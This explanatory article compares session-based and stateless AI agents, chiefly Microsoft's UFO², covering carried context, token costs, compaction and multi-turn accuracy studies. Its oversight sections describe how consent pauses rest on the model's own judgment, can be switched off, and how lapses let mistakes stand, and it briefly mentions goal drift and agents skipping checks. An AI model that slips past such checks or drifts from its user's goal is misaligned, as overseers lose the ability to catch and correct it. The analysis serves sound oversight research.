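# Session-based and stateless AI agents: does working in rounds keep people in control?

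## What is the difference between a stateless agent and a session-based one?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account, or a PC's mouse and keyboard. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action.

A stateless, or one-shot, agent takes one instruction, runs to the end and keeps nothing for the next request. A session-based agent keeps what it has gathered and done, so a person can come back with a correction and continue from there. This distinction comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UFO²*, a paper by a Microsoft team about a system that operates Windows applications for a user. They contrast their "session-based execution model" with "stateless one-shot agents" and argue that working in rounds preserves transparency and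 human oversight. Whether it does depends a good deal on what a session physically consists of.

### The model keeps nothing between calls

A program sends text to a language model and gets text back, and the exchange leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". The developer therefore always sends the full history of the conversation, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. When someone asks a chatbot a second question, the request contains her first question, the first answer and the new question, and the model reads all of it from the beginning.

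Only the model's training and the text of the current request can shape its reply. The model can appear to remember earlier exchanges because the software stores their text and sends it again. That text may not be an accurate record. The software can shorten the history or drop parts of it, and Anthropic points out that a developer can write earlier replies that its model Claude never produced.

The context window, which is the most text a model can read at one time, limits the length of that text. OpenAI measures it in tokens, which are chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word, and includes the model's answer and reasoning in the total. The limit is now high. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens to about 500 pages.

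### Steps, rounds and sessions

A step is one action by the agent, such as a click, a command or a tool call. Microsoft's *AppAgent Processing Strategy* describes four parts to each step in UFO². First, the software takes a screenshot of the application, lists its buttons, menus and text boxes, and draws a numbered label on each. Second, it assembles a prompt and calls the model. The prompt contains the user's request, the current subtask and plan, the screenshots, the list of controls, any help text or past examples that seem relevant, and a record of earlier actions. In Microsoft's example, the Export button in a Word document has label 12, and the model returns an instruction to left-click control 12. Third, the software performs the click. Fourth, it records the result, and it then builds the next prompt from scratch.

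A failed screenshot or model call stops the step, but a failure in the fourth part, recording the result, does not, because Microsoft's engineers did not want a memory fault to block the work. That is a sensible choice for getting tasks done, but it means an agent can carry on with part of its history missing.

A round is one request from the person and all the steps the agent takes to answer it. Microsoft's *Round* describes a loop that repeats the step, switches to another application when needed, saves a screenshot at the end of each subtask, and stops on success, on an error or at a step limit. The limit counts steps over the whole session, so a long first round leaves fewer for later corrections. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes much the same loop, called a run, which ends when the model gives a final answer without calling any more tools. In both systems, the model's output mostly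 determines when a round ends, and a round may take two steps or fifty. A pause for permission does not end the round, and OpenAI advises developers to treat approvals "as paused runs, not as new turns".

A session is a bounded stretch of work in which an agent keeps its context across several requests. In code, it is an outer loop that runs the rounds. In Microsoft's *Session*, the software asks the user for a request, runs a round on it, and asks what comes next. It then starts another round with the same shared data, and continues this way until the user types "N". The context carried from earlier rounds into the next one, called the carried context, includes messages, intermediate results, progress and application state (the condition of the programs and files the agent works on).

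Despite the name, a stateless agent keeps a history while it runs. At step 30, its prompt contains some record of steps 1 to 29, because without one it could not finish anything longer than a few clicks. The software discards that record when the round ends. The technical difference between the two designs is whether the first prompt of the second round contains anything from the first round.

### What UFO² keeps

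UFO² is a team of agents. A coordinator, the HostAgent, splits a request into subtasks and gives each one to an AppAgent, a specialist for a single program such as Excel or Outlook. The specialists have separate logs, so they share results through a record that Zhang and colleagues call the blackboard and describe as append-only, meaning that agents add entries and do not overwrite old ones. The software also keeps an object with the basic session facts listed in Microsoft's *Context*, and a store of knowledge that remains after the session ends.

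| Store | What it holds | Which agents use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private log | One agent's actions, results and written reasoning | That agent | The session |
| Blackboard | Questions to the user and her answers, past requests, steps taken, selected screenshots | All of them | The session, or longer if the software saves it to a file |
| Context object | Current request and subtask, step counts, costs, the application's window and process name | All of them, in every round | The session, with parts that can go to a file |
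| Knowledge store | Help documents and worked examples from successful runs | Any agent with a similar task | Across sessions |

The software can store more than the model reads. The private log holds every step, but the sample code in Microsoft's *Memory System*, which covers the successor UFO³, puts only the last five steps into the prompt. A person who opens the log afterwards may therefore see a step that was no longer in the prompt when the model acted. In the same document, the function that turns the blackboard into prompt text includes every entry.

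During a round, the context object holds the user's message as the current request. When the round ends, the software copies the message to the blackboard, and in later rounds the model receives it as one line in a list of past requests. Although the blackboard is called "append-only", it has a documented function that empties it, and Microsoft recommends doing so at the start of a new session.

The session holds application state only by reference. If the agent is working in Word, for example, the context object contains the name of the Word process and a link to the open window, but the document itself stays in Word. When the software saves the session to a file, it keeps the process name but not the live link, so a restored session must find the window again.

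### An expense report, both ways

Suppose a woman wants an agent to deal with her October expenses. The receipts are in her email, the company has an expense sheet, and the finished sheet goes to her manager by mail.

With a session she can split the job. Her first request covers the receipts and the sheet. The HostAgent starts with Outlook, where one AppAgent goes through her messages and writes eleven amounts with their dates and vendors to the blackboard. A second AppAgent enters them into Excel. The round ends, and the software asks her what comes next. She has reconsidered two things, and tells the agent to leave out travel and to send nothing before she has seen it.

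The prompt for this second round contains her new sentence, her first request, the eleven receipts, the steps so far and the name of the open workbook, so "travel" can refer to three rows that the agent typed in a minute ago. The agent deletes them, corrects the total and stops. The other half of her sentence is a standing instruction, a rule that applies to all later steps. The software has to keep including it in the prompt for it to have any effect in later rounds.

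With a stateless agent, she knows she will get one run for the same job, so she puts everything into one instruction, including the mailing. The agent takes similar steps, fills in eleven rows, and mails the sheet to her manager with the flights and the hotel still in it. Her second message, which says to leave out travel and send nothing, starts a new run. The first prompt of that run contains her message and a screenshot of her desktop, but not the receipts, the manager's name, or any record that the agent has sent an email. If the workbook is still open, the model may work out what she means from the screenshot. Otherwise, it has to ask or guess.

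She can get round this with a longer instruction that tells the agent to open the October sheet in the finance folder, delete the rows for the flights and the hotel, correct the total, and not email the sheet to anyone. This works, but she has to remember the context herself and type it out.

This comparison slightly overstates the session's advantage. If she had included the mailing in her first request to the session-based agent, the sheet would have gone out in the first round, and her second thoughts would have come just as late. The user of a one-shot agent can also ask for the sheet alone and mail it by hand. She could stop early because of how she divided the work. The session gave her short, vague second sentence something to refer to.

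### Three things that people call memory

The example also shows three separate things that often share one name. One is the transcript, the running record of messages, actions and results that the software uses to build each prompt. If the software deletes the transcript, the agent starts blank.

Under either design, the changes the agent has already made also remain when the transcript is cleared, including the rows in the sheet and the email in the manager's inbox. Conversely, if the woman closes the workbook without saving, the eleven rows are gone, but the blackboard still lists them as entered, and the next prompt will contain a false statement about her sheet. UFO² partly protects against this by taking a new screenshot at every step, but the screenshot can correct the record only if the sheet is in view.

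The last is long-term memory, which consists of notes or files that an agent reads again in later sessions. In UFO², these include worked examples that the software draws from successful runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps a file of notes about commands it learned and mistakes to avoid, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, at the start of a conversation. An agent with such a file is not strictly stateless, even if the user gives it one instruction at a time and never replies.

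### The cost of reading everything again

Resending the history has a price, and the sums are easy. Say each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record: the model's reply, the result of the action, a description of the screen. Say also that the software sends the whole record every time. Step 1 reads 2,000 tokens, step 2 reads 4,000, and step 50 reads 100,000. The total for the run is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens.

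Over 50 steps, the agent produced 100,000 tokens of new material, and the model read 2.55 million tokens in total. The size of the prompt grows linearly, as Anthropic's *Context windows* also describes, but the total reading grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, reaching 10.1 million tokens after 100 steps. Fixed text adds to this total. Claude Code, for example, begins with a system prompt (the maker's instructions to the model) of about 4,200 tokens, which adds another 210,000 over 50 steps.

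In a session, corrections use many tokens because they come at the end, when the record is longest. Suppose the expense job took 50 steps and the second round takes ten more. The session agent reads 1.11 million tokens over those ten steps. A fresh agent taking ten steps of the same size would read 110,000, about a tenth as much, though it would probably need a few extra steps to find the sheet. Providers can reduce the cost by caching the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but caching does not free any space in the context window. At 2,000 tokens a step, a 200,000-token window is full after 100 steps and a million-token window after 500.

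Software can keep the prompt short by sending only the latest steps, as Microsoft's sample code does. With a five-step limit, the model would read 480,000 tokens over the 50-step run instead of 2.55 million, but it would no longer have access to anything older unless the software stored it elsewhere, which is one use of the blackboard. Software can also get more actions out of each call. UFO² lets the model propose a batch of actions, and before each one the software checks that the button or field is still visible and enabled. If the check fails, the software drops the rest of the batch and requests a new plan from the model. Zhang and colleagues report that this cut the cost of model calls by up to 51.5%.

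When the context window fills in a long session, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the software replaces the older turns with it. The developer can ask for a summary at a chosen moment or set a number of tokens that triggers one, and the most recent turns can stay word for word. Compaction is done partly to save space and partly because, according to Anthropic, the quality of a model's responses falls as a conversation grows.

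Suppose the software in the worked example compacts after step 50, replacing the 100,000 tokens with a summary of 5,000. At step 51, the model then reads 7,000 tokens instead of 102,000. Over 100 steps it reads 5.35 million tokens, plus about 100,000 for the call that writes the summary, instead of 10.1 million. Long sessions would hardly be feasible without compaction. But from step 51 on, the woman's request to see the sheet first reaches the model only if the summary includes it. Anthropic suggests that developers write their own summarization prompt when the default one drops something that a later turn needs.

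### Mixed designs

Most working systems combine the two designs. The most common arrangement is a stateless model inside software that stores sessions, which leaves developers to choose where to keep the history. OpenAI offers four options. The application can keep the history and resend it, or a session store that the developer controls can do so. OpenAI can also keep the history on its own servers, either as a lasting conversation with its own identifier or as a chain in which each request refers to the previous response. OpenAI recommends picking one option, because if the application resends history that the server also holds, the same material may appear in the prompt twice.

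Storing the history on the server changes what is sent over the network, but the model still reads the whole history. When a developer sends only a pointer to the last response, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input. Storage times vary widely. OpenAI keeps single responses for 30 days by default and puts no such limit on items in a conversation. With message threads, a trial feature from Anthropic, the server holds the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. If a user took an hour to review her expense sheet, the thread would expire before she finished, and her application would need its own copy of the history to continue.

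A session doesn't have to stay on one machine. *Context & Session*, from the documentation of AgentScope, a framework for building agents, shows a session stored in a shared database so that one computer can start a conversation and another can resume it.

Session-based software can also run without a user present. In its service mode, UFO² receives a request from a server, runs one round and closes the session without prompting a user, so it is effectively a one-shot agent. Microsoft lists two other kinds of session that run without prompting a user for the next request. One replays a saved plan, and the other reads its requests from files. All three use the same session components as the interactive mode, including the logs, blackboard and context object.

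## Why are sessions said to keep people in control?

Software can keep a session going with nobody at the keyboard, so the argument that sessions keep people in control has to rest on what a person can do during and between rounds. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in two short paragraphs of a long engineering paper. They write that because context carries over between rounds, users can refine an earlier instruction, start a follow-up task, or step in when the agent meets an ambiguous or unsafe operation. They say this lets a person and an agent work towards the result of a complex task "while preserving transparency and human oversight".

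Sessions clearly let people refine and add to their requests. The woman with the expense report could type "leave out travel" because the session still held the rows she meant. Oversight is a bigger claim, because it depends on what people and agents do, and a design can only make it possible. The paper also describes a pause for consent, a readable log and a separate desktop for the agent, which should help.

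### The pause for consent

At an approval prompt, the agent pauses and asks a person to allow one action. Zhang and colleagues want one before an agent deletes important files, closes a program with unsaved work or switches on a webcam. When an AppAgent identifies an action that fits the risk criteria, it enters a state called PENDING and continues only if the user agrees; otherwise the software drops the action. Users and administrators can change the criteria by rewriting a prompt.

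The criteria are therefore text that the model reads and applies. Microsoft's *AppAgent State Machine* documents a later version with separate states for consent (CONFIRM) and for questions such as what to call a file (PENDING). The model opens either state by putting the state's name in the status field of the same reply that selects the button to click. If the model mistakes a delete button for an archive button, it has no reason to ask for consent, and the software does not open CONFIRM by itself.

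Both states can be turned off. With the safeguard off, the agent performs the action without asking, and with questions off, it makes its best guess. In the published code, when the user rejects an AppAgent's action, the software ends the subtask and marks it FINISH, the same status it gives a success, and the HostAgent plans its next move from there. According to Microsoft's *HostAgent State Machine*, a refusal at the HostAgent's own level instead leads to FAIL and ends the round, which seems more sensible.

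Microsoft describes the limits of such pauses in its preview documentation for Copilot Studio, a product for building business agents. Review requests there also depend on the model's judgment and may not appear when a person would want one. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on them as a "safety fail-safe". If nobody answers a request before the deadline, the run stops. In its own evaluations, Microsoft found that the feature generally works as expected.

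A pause enforced by the software would be more dependable. Microsoft's *RM570434* (2026), a September roadmap entry for a feature in development, describes a switch for each tool that holds every call until a person approves it, regardless of the agent's instructions. With that switch on for the email tool, the woman's sheet could not be sent without approval, even if the model classed sending it as harmless. The person can also approve a tool for the rest of the session, which is convenient but removes most of the protection.

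### The log and the second desktop

UFO² records its prompts, the model's replies, the state of the screen and any errors. If a setting is turned on, the software compiles this material when the session ends into a document with a timeline, the agent's written reasoning and screenshots. Microsoft's *Markdown Log Viewer* recommends the document for debugging, documentation, analysis and reporting. Zhang and colleagues believe that the records foster transparency and accountability, which is a fair claim for developers and auditors. The document is less useful to the person giving the instructions, because it arrives after her last round, when she can no longer correct anything in that session.

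The separate desktop, called Picture-in-Picture, is a movable window that holds a working copy of the user's desktop. It runs as a second Windows session on the same machine, with its own mouse and keyboard input, so the agent and the user do not move each other's pointer. A small panel on the main desktop shows progress, relays questions and lets the user cancel the task.

The window keeps the agent's clicks away from the user's work, but what the agent does there can still have effects outside it. Programs in the window run with her identity, credentials and network access, so an email the agent sends from there goes out just as if she had sent it herself. The window's purpose also conflicts with supervision. In their online documentation, Zhang and colleagues promote it as a way to carry on with email, browsing or coding while the agent automates Excel reports, and she can minimize it.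 An undated copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, marks the feature as "coming soon".

A stateless agent could pause for consent, write a log and work in its own window just as well. The advantage of a session is that a person who finds something wrong need only give a short correction. This advantage depends on the settings. The defaults in Microsoft's *System Configuration (system.yaml)* allow only one round, which comes close to a one-shot agent. The settings recommended for production allow three rounds and turn the safeguard on.

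### Five conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Zhang and colleagues' claim implies a safety case, though they don't present one. To find it, we can ask what has to go right for an agent's mistake to be repaired. Suppose the agent has entered a hotel bill twice in the expense sheet. Working in a session protects the woman from this mistake only if all of the following are true.

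1. She can see what matters. The duplicate has to appear somewhere she will look, while looking still helps. This excludes a row outside the visible part of the sheet, a closing message that gives only the total, and a log that arrives after the last round.
2. She notices and steps in. An intervention is anything a person does during a task to correct, redirect, pause or stop the agent. This condition excludes the user who is at lunch and the one who approves prompts out of habit.
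3. The agent changes course. This excludes an agent that apologizes and leaves the row where it is, one that deletes the wrong row, and one that mails the sheet before it reads her message.
4. Her instruction lasts. If she tells the agent to check every hotel bill for duplicates, the rule must still apply forty steps later. A rule that disappears when the software shortens the history does not meet this condition.
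5. Someone can undo the damage. Deleting a row is easy. This condition excludes the email her manager has already read, the payment that has gone through, and the deleted file without a backup.

The list describes a mistake that has already happened. An approval prompt comes before the action, so it doesn't need the last condition, that the action can be reversed, because an email the agent never sent leaves nothing to undo. In rounds, the person's turn usually comes after the agent has finished everything it did in that round. The argument for rounds therefore depends heavily on being able to reverse the agent's actions, although Zhang and colleagues hardly discuss this.

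### What the odds look like

Some invented numbers show how demanding the list is. Say that each condition holds in 90% of cases, and that whether one holds has no bearing on the others. All five then hold in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59% of cases. In the other 41%, the mistake stands or comes back. Making one of the five conditions certain raises the total only to 66%. To reach 90% overall, each would have to hold about 97.9% of the time.

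In practice the conditions are not independent, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose there are 100 mistakes and each of the five conditions fails on ten of them. If all five fail on the same ten, the session helps with the other 90. If the failures never overlap, it helps with only 50. The possible range is therefore 50% to 90%, and 59% is near the bottom of it.

Some failures probably cluster in long sessions. The woman has more to read and more time to get tired, the software is more likely to shorten the history, and there are more finished actions to reverse. Clustering improves the average, but it concentrates the failures in long, complicated jobs, which are often the ones where a mistake does the most harm. An agent that asks about every click lets her see everything, but she may well stop reading the requests.

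Rounds have an advantage that multiplying the five numbers together leaves out. If she misses the duplicate after the first round, she may spot it after the second. With two independent 59% chances, she would catch it 1 − 0.41² ≈ 83% of the time. Her second look is unlikely to be independent, because someone who has accepted a sheet once has little reason to check it again, and the sheet may have gone out by then. Still, the second chance is probably the best quantitative argument for sessions, and Zhang and colleagues do not make it.

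### What the UFO² team measured

The paper's experiments do not test any of this. Zhang and colleagues ran UFO² on two existing sets of Windows tasks: 154 in Windows Agent Arena, across 15 applications, and 49 in OSWorld-W. Each task ran independently, with a limit of 30 steps, and a script checked whether the result was correct. They counted how many tasks the agent completed and how many steps it needed, and they describe no person following along.

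With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, UFO² completed 30.5% of the first set (47 tasks) and 32.7% of the second (16 tasks). OpenAI's computer-using agent, Operator, completed 20.8% (32 tasks) and 14.3% (7 tasks). These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025 and are now only of historical interest.

In the other experiments, the team compared methods of detecting buttons, added 12 direct commands for Office programs, let the model plan several actions at once, replaced the AppAgents with Operator, tried other models and timed each stage. No experiment included a second round, a refused action or a person making a correction. The team sorted the failures of a basic version by hand into bad plans, bad execution and controls that the agent failed to detect. The team also writes that the safeguard "significantly reduces the likelihood of executing harmful operations", but reports no measurement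 of this.

One experiment came somewhat closer to testing carried context by letting the agent look up as many as three earlier successful runs. The success rate rose by two or three percentage points in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, with o1 on the larger set, it fell from 25.3% to 20.8%, or about seven tasks. The text nevertheless describes o1's improvements as consistent across both sets.

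The paper's sentence about oversight states an untested design goal, so it is not evidence that sessions keep people in control. An engineering paper does not have to test every remark about its design, and this one has plenty of other results. A proper test would need human participants. Researchers could give two groups the same jobs with planted mistakes, with one group using a session-based agent and the other a stateless one, and count how many mistakes each group caught, corrected and reversed.

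### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to monitor the system and understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure.

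Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one for expense sheets probably would not. Under the same draft, regulators would assess a complex agentic system as a whole. Adding a human overseer would not change a system's high-risk classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

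Those duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 originally covered the Annex III uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to the later dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

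If UFO² had to meet Article 14 today, its progress panel would help because it works while the agent is running. The cancel button would help only partly. Zhang and colleagues do not explain what state a cancelled task leaves the applications in, and an agent that halts after updating one of two linked spreadsheets has not reached a safe state. The power to reverse an output also means something different for an agent. A recruiter can reverse a recommendation by ignoring it, but ignoring an email that the agent has already sent does not undo it. Article 14 has no direct counterpart to the condition that an instruction must last.

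The article is also fairly weak on attention. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that providers must enable people to be aware of automation bias, but many of its causes, such as workload, tiredness and training, lie with the organisation that uses the system or with its staff. They see a considerable risk that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists. They think the duty should require measures that make the bias less likely, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also warn about the opposite error, in which overseers learn to distrust good output.

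Proving a breach would be hard, because a single bad approval does not show that bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking decision times for signs of inattention. A detailed session log could be useful evidence, though it comes too late to help the user during the task. Traceability also matters for the agent's own behaviour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Its proposed remedy starts with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects.

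## How does carrying context from round to round change what an agent does?

When an agent carries context from round to round, a person can leave out of later messages what she has already said. Suppose someone asks an agent for a good restaurant in New York, adds that she is vegan, changes New York to Brooklyn, and then says "book it". Only her first message makes sense on its own. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish three things people do in later rounds: add a detail, change a detail, and switch to a related task that reuses earlier details.

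Earlier messages also help software find the right information. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested systems that search a collection of documents before each answer, while a simulated user gave one clue per message. When the software searched with only the latest message, answers scored 16.3% lower than when the user asked the full question at once. When it searched with all the user's messages so far, they scored 11.7% lower. But BM25, an older method that matches keywords, lost more with the full history than with the latest message alone, probably because the extra words matched irrelevant documents.

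Continuing half-finished work is harder, because things may have changed since the agent last looked. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 161 service tasks that require information from earlier sessions with the same customer. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 48% all three times. Agents mostly failed by skipping checks, such as looking up the customer's membership status. Merin and colleagues think the history led agents to wrongly assume they already knew the customer's situation.

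Carried context also includes everything the agent itself wrote in earlier rounds, including its mistakes, and this seems to cause much of the trouble.

### One instruction in several pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*. The researchers tested whether a model does as well when a user spreads an instruction over several messages as when she gives it all at once. The models worked in plain chat, so each round was one message and one reply.

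Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing tests. A language model split each one into reworded pieces, and the researchers checked the results by hand. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

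GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, played the user. It revealed at most one piece of information per message and chose whichever piece fitted the conversation best. Nobody told the tested model that more was coming. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left.

The six kinds of task were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, answers to maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. The team tested 15 models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ran each instruction ten times in each format, which came to more than 200,000 conversations.

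A control format joined all the pieces in one message, as a list. If the rewording had lost information, models would have done badly here too. They kept 95.1% of their original score. With the pieces spread over several messages, they scored 39% lower on average than with the original instruction, and every model lost ground on every task. The results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, are typical (all scores are out of 100):

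| Task | Complete instruction | Pieces joined in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands for other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is an average of relative losses, so GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as a loss of about half.

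The team repeated every instruction ten times, which let them separate a loss of aptitude from a loss of reliability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly its best run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good and bad runs. Splitting the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

If a model's success rate falls from 90% to 60%, it may have lost aptitude, meaning that it now solves six problems out of ten every time and fails the other four every time. Or it may have lost reliability, meaning that it can still solve nearly every problem, but only does so in six or seven runs out of ten. The results looked more like a loss of reliability, so a user doesn't learn much from one session that went well.

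Making the model's word choice less random barely helped when instructions were split across turns. With randomness set to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions but stayed near 30 on split ones, even when the simulated user's randomness was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Reminders helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. The split score rose to 65.3 when the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message, and to 76.6 when the user instead added one last message restating everything.

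That last message contained the same full instruction as the joined format, where GPT-4o scored 90.9, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points. This is probably the paper's clearest measurement of harm from carried context.

How far this applies to real sessions is debatable. Laban and colleagues believe their simulation understates the problem, because real users are messier and may never supply everything the model needs. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), adds that the scoring favored the split format, since a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

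But after a wrong answer, the simulated user moved on to the next piece, where a real person might have pointed out the error. The question about Jay's snowballs also had no answer when the user first asked it, whereas the woman with the expense report began with a request that the agent could carry out, and then corrected the result.

### Guesses that stay in the conversation

A model that answers the opening question about Jay has to make up the missing numbers. Laban and colleagues argue that these guesses stay in the conversation and the model keeps building on them. In the code and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

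This is only a correlation, and the problems on which models guess early may be harder in other ways. But the lengths of the answers support the same conclusion. Answers grew with each new attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the instructions were complete. The models seem to have patched their old answers when they should have started over.

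The models also used some messages more than others. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents in each message, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the latest message, compared with about 8% each for documents from the second and third messages. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

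*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

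The average score over all tasks rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benefit depended heavily on the task. Scores rose by 0.22 for software commands but fell by 0.13 for code. This may be because a half-written program is worth keeping and a wrong guess at a command is not.

Some of the rescues may be luck, since a model can give a different answer when it runs the same conversation again. Li and colleagues checked this for one small model, Qwen3-14B, on 40 conversations that had gone badly. Blanking the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than a plain rerun did.

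They also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt the result. In 63.7% of them, at least one edit improved the score. However, most edits had no effect on the score, and about one in ten lowered it. The harmful replies were only slightly more likely to come early, so deleting the first guess is not a dependable fix, and software designers have no simple rule for which parts of a conversation to remove.

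Some tasks don't suffer from being split into rounds. When Laban and colleagues had models translate a German document two sentences at a time, GPT-4o scored 40.9, against 35.9 when it received the whole document at once. New sentences do not make the earlier translations wrong. Typing receipts into a sheet one by one is similar. A new rule about which expenses count is more like the snowball problem, because it can change rows the agent has already filled in.

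*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to the model misunderstanding what the user means, rather than to a basic lack of ability, and argues that bigger models alone will not solve this. It proposes adding a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction before the assistant answers. The paper's explanation fits the good scores in the joined format. It fits less well with the recap result, where GPT-4o had every requirement in its last message and still did worse than it would have without the earlier conversation.

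### Does it still happen with newer models?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the models still lost accuracy, but the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Results improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Li and colleagues ran their own version in 2026 with 627 instructions from the same six kinds of task. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest drop, so a model's one-shot score is a poor guide to how it will do in a session.

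These losses are in points and are not directly comparable with the 39%. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, which allows a rough check. Its six scores in the original table fall by 28 points on average, compared with 19 in the retest. Because the model is the same, differences in the set-up must explain much of that gap. For example, the retest scored only the final answer and used the least random setting. Within the retest, Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's, which is a fairer estimate of progress. OpenAI and xAI have since released newer models, so today's loss may be smaller still.

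Handa and Azad found a milder effect with factual questions. Without documents to search, their ten models scored 17% lower when the clues came one at a time. When the models had documents and the search used all the user's messages, the average loss was the 11.7% already mentioned, and unreliability rose by 47%. Rewording the question caused part of the loss, even without a conversation. For some search methods, repeating the earlier clues almost closed the gap.

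At least one system did no worse when a question was split into separate messages. *SCB* (2026) tested five systems that converse in speech, and one of them, LEGO, scored 77.5% whether it received the complete question, the pieces joined together, or the pieces as separate messages. GPT-4o Realtime scored higher with separate messages (76.6%) than with the complete question (70.0%), and highest with the pieces joined (81.6%). At the other extreme, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.0% to 55.0%.

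### Changing a detail and changing the task

People in a session often change their minds, which the original experiment left out. Tack and colleagues took tasks with known answers and invented a history for each one. The simulated user might begin with a different number or a different task, and then work her way to the original request by the last message. The final answer can therefore be scored just like an answer to the original request. The table gives results for GPT 5.5, in percent:

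| What the user did | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details twice | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details twice | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched tasks twice | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Did all of these | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Changing a detail, such as saying "Brooklyn, not New York", did little harm. The software score rose by four points, but that is only two tasks out of 50. Adding details did little harm in maths but much more in web research, where GPT 5.5 may have spent its early searches on an incomplete question. Switching tasks did the most damage in maths and database queries.

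Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent gradually moving away from the goal its user set. Tack and colleagues found something close to the reverse, in which the old goal continues to influence the agent after the user has dropped it. At the end of each round, they asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. It answered correctly 96% of the time after two changes of detail, but only 82% of the time after two changes of task.

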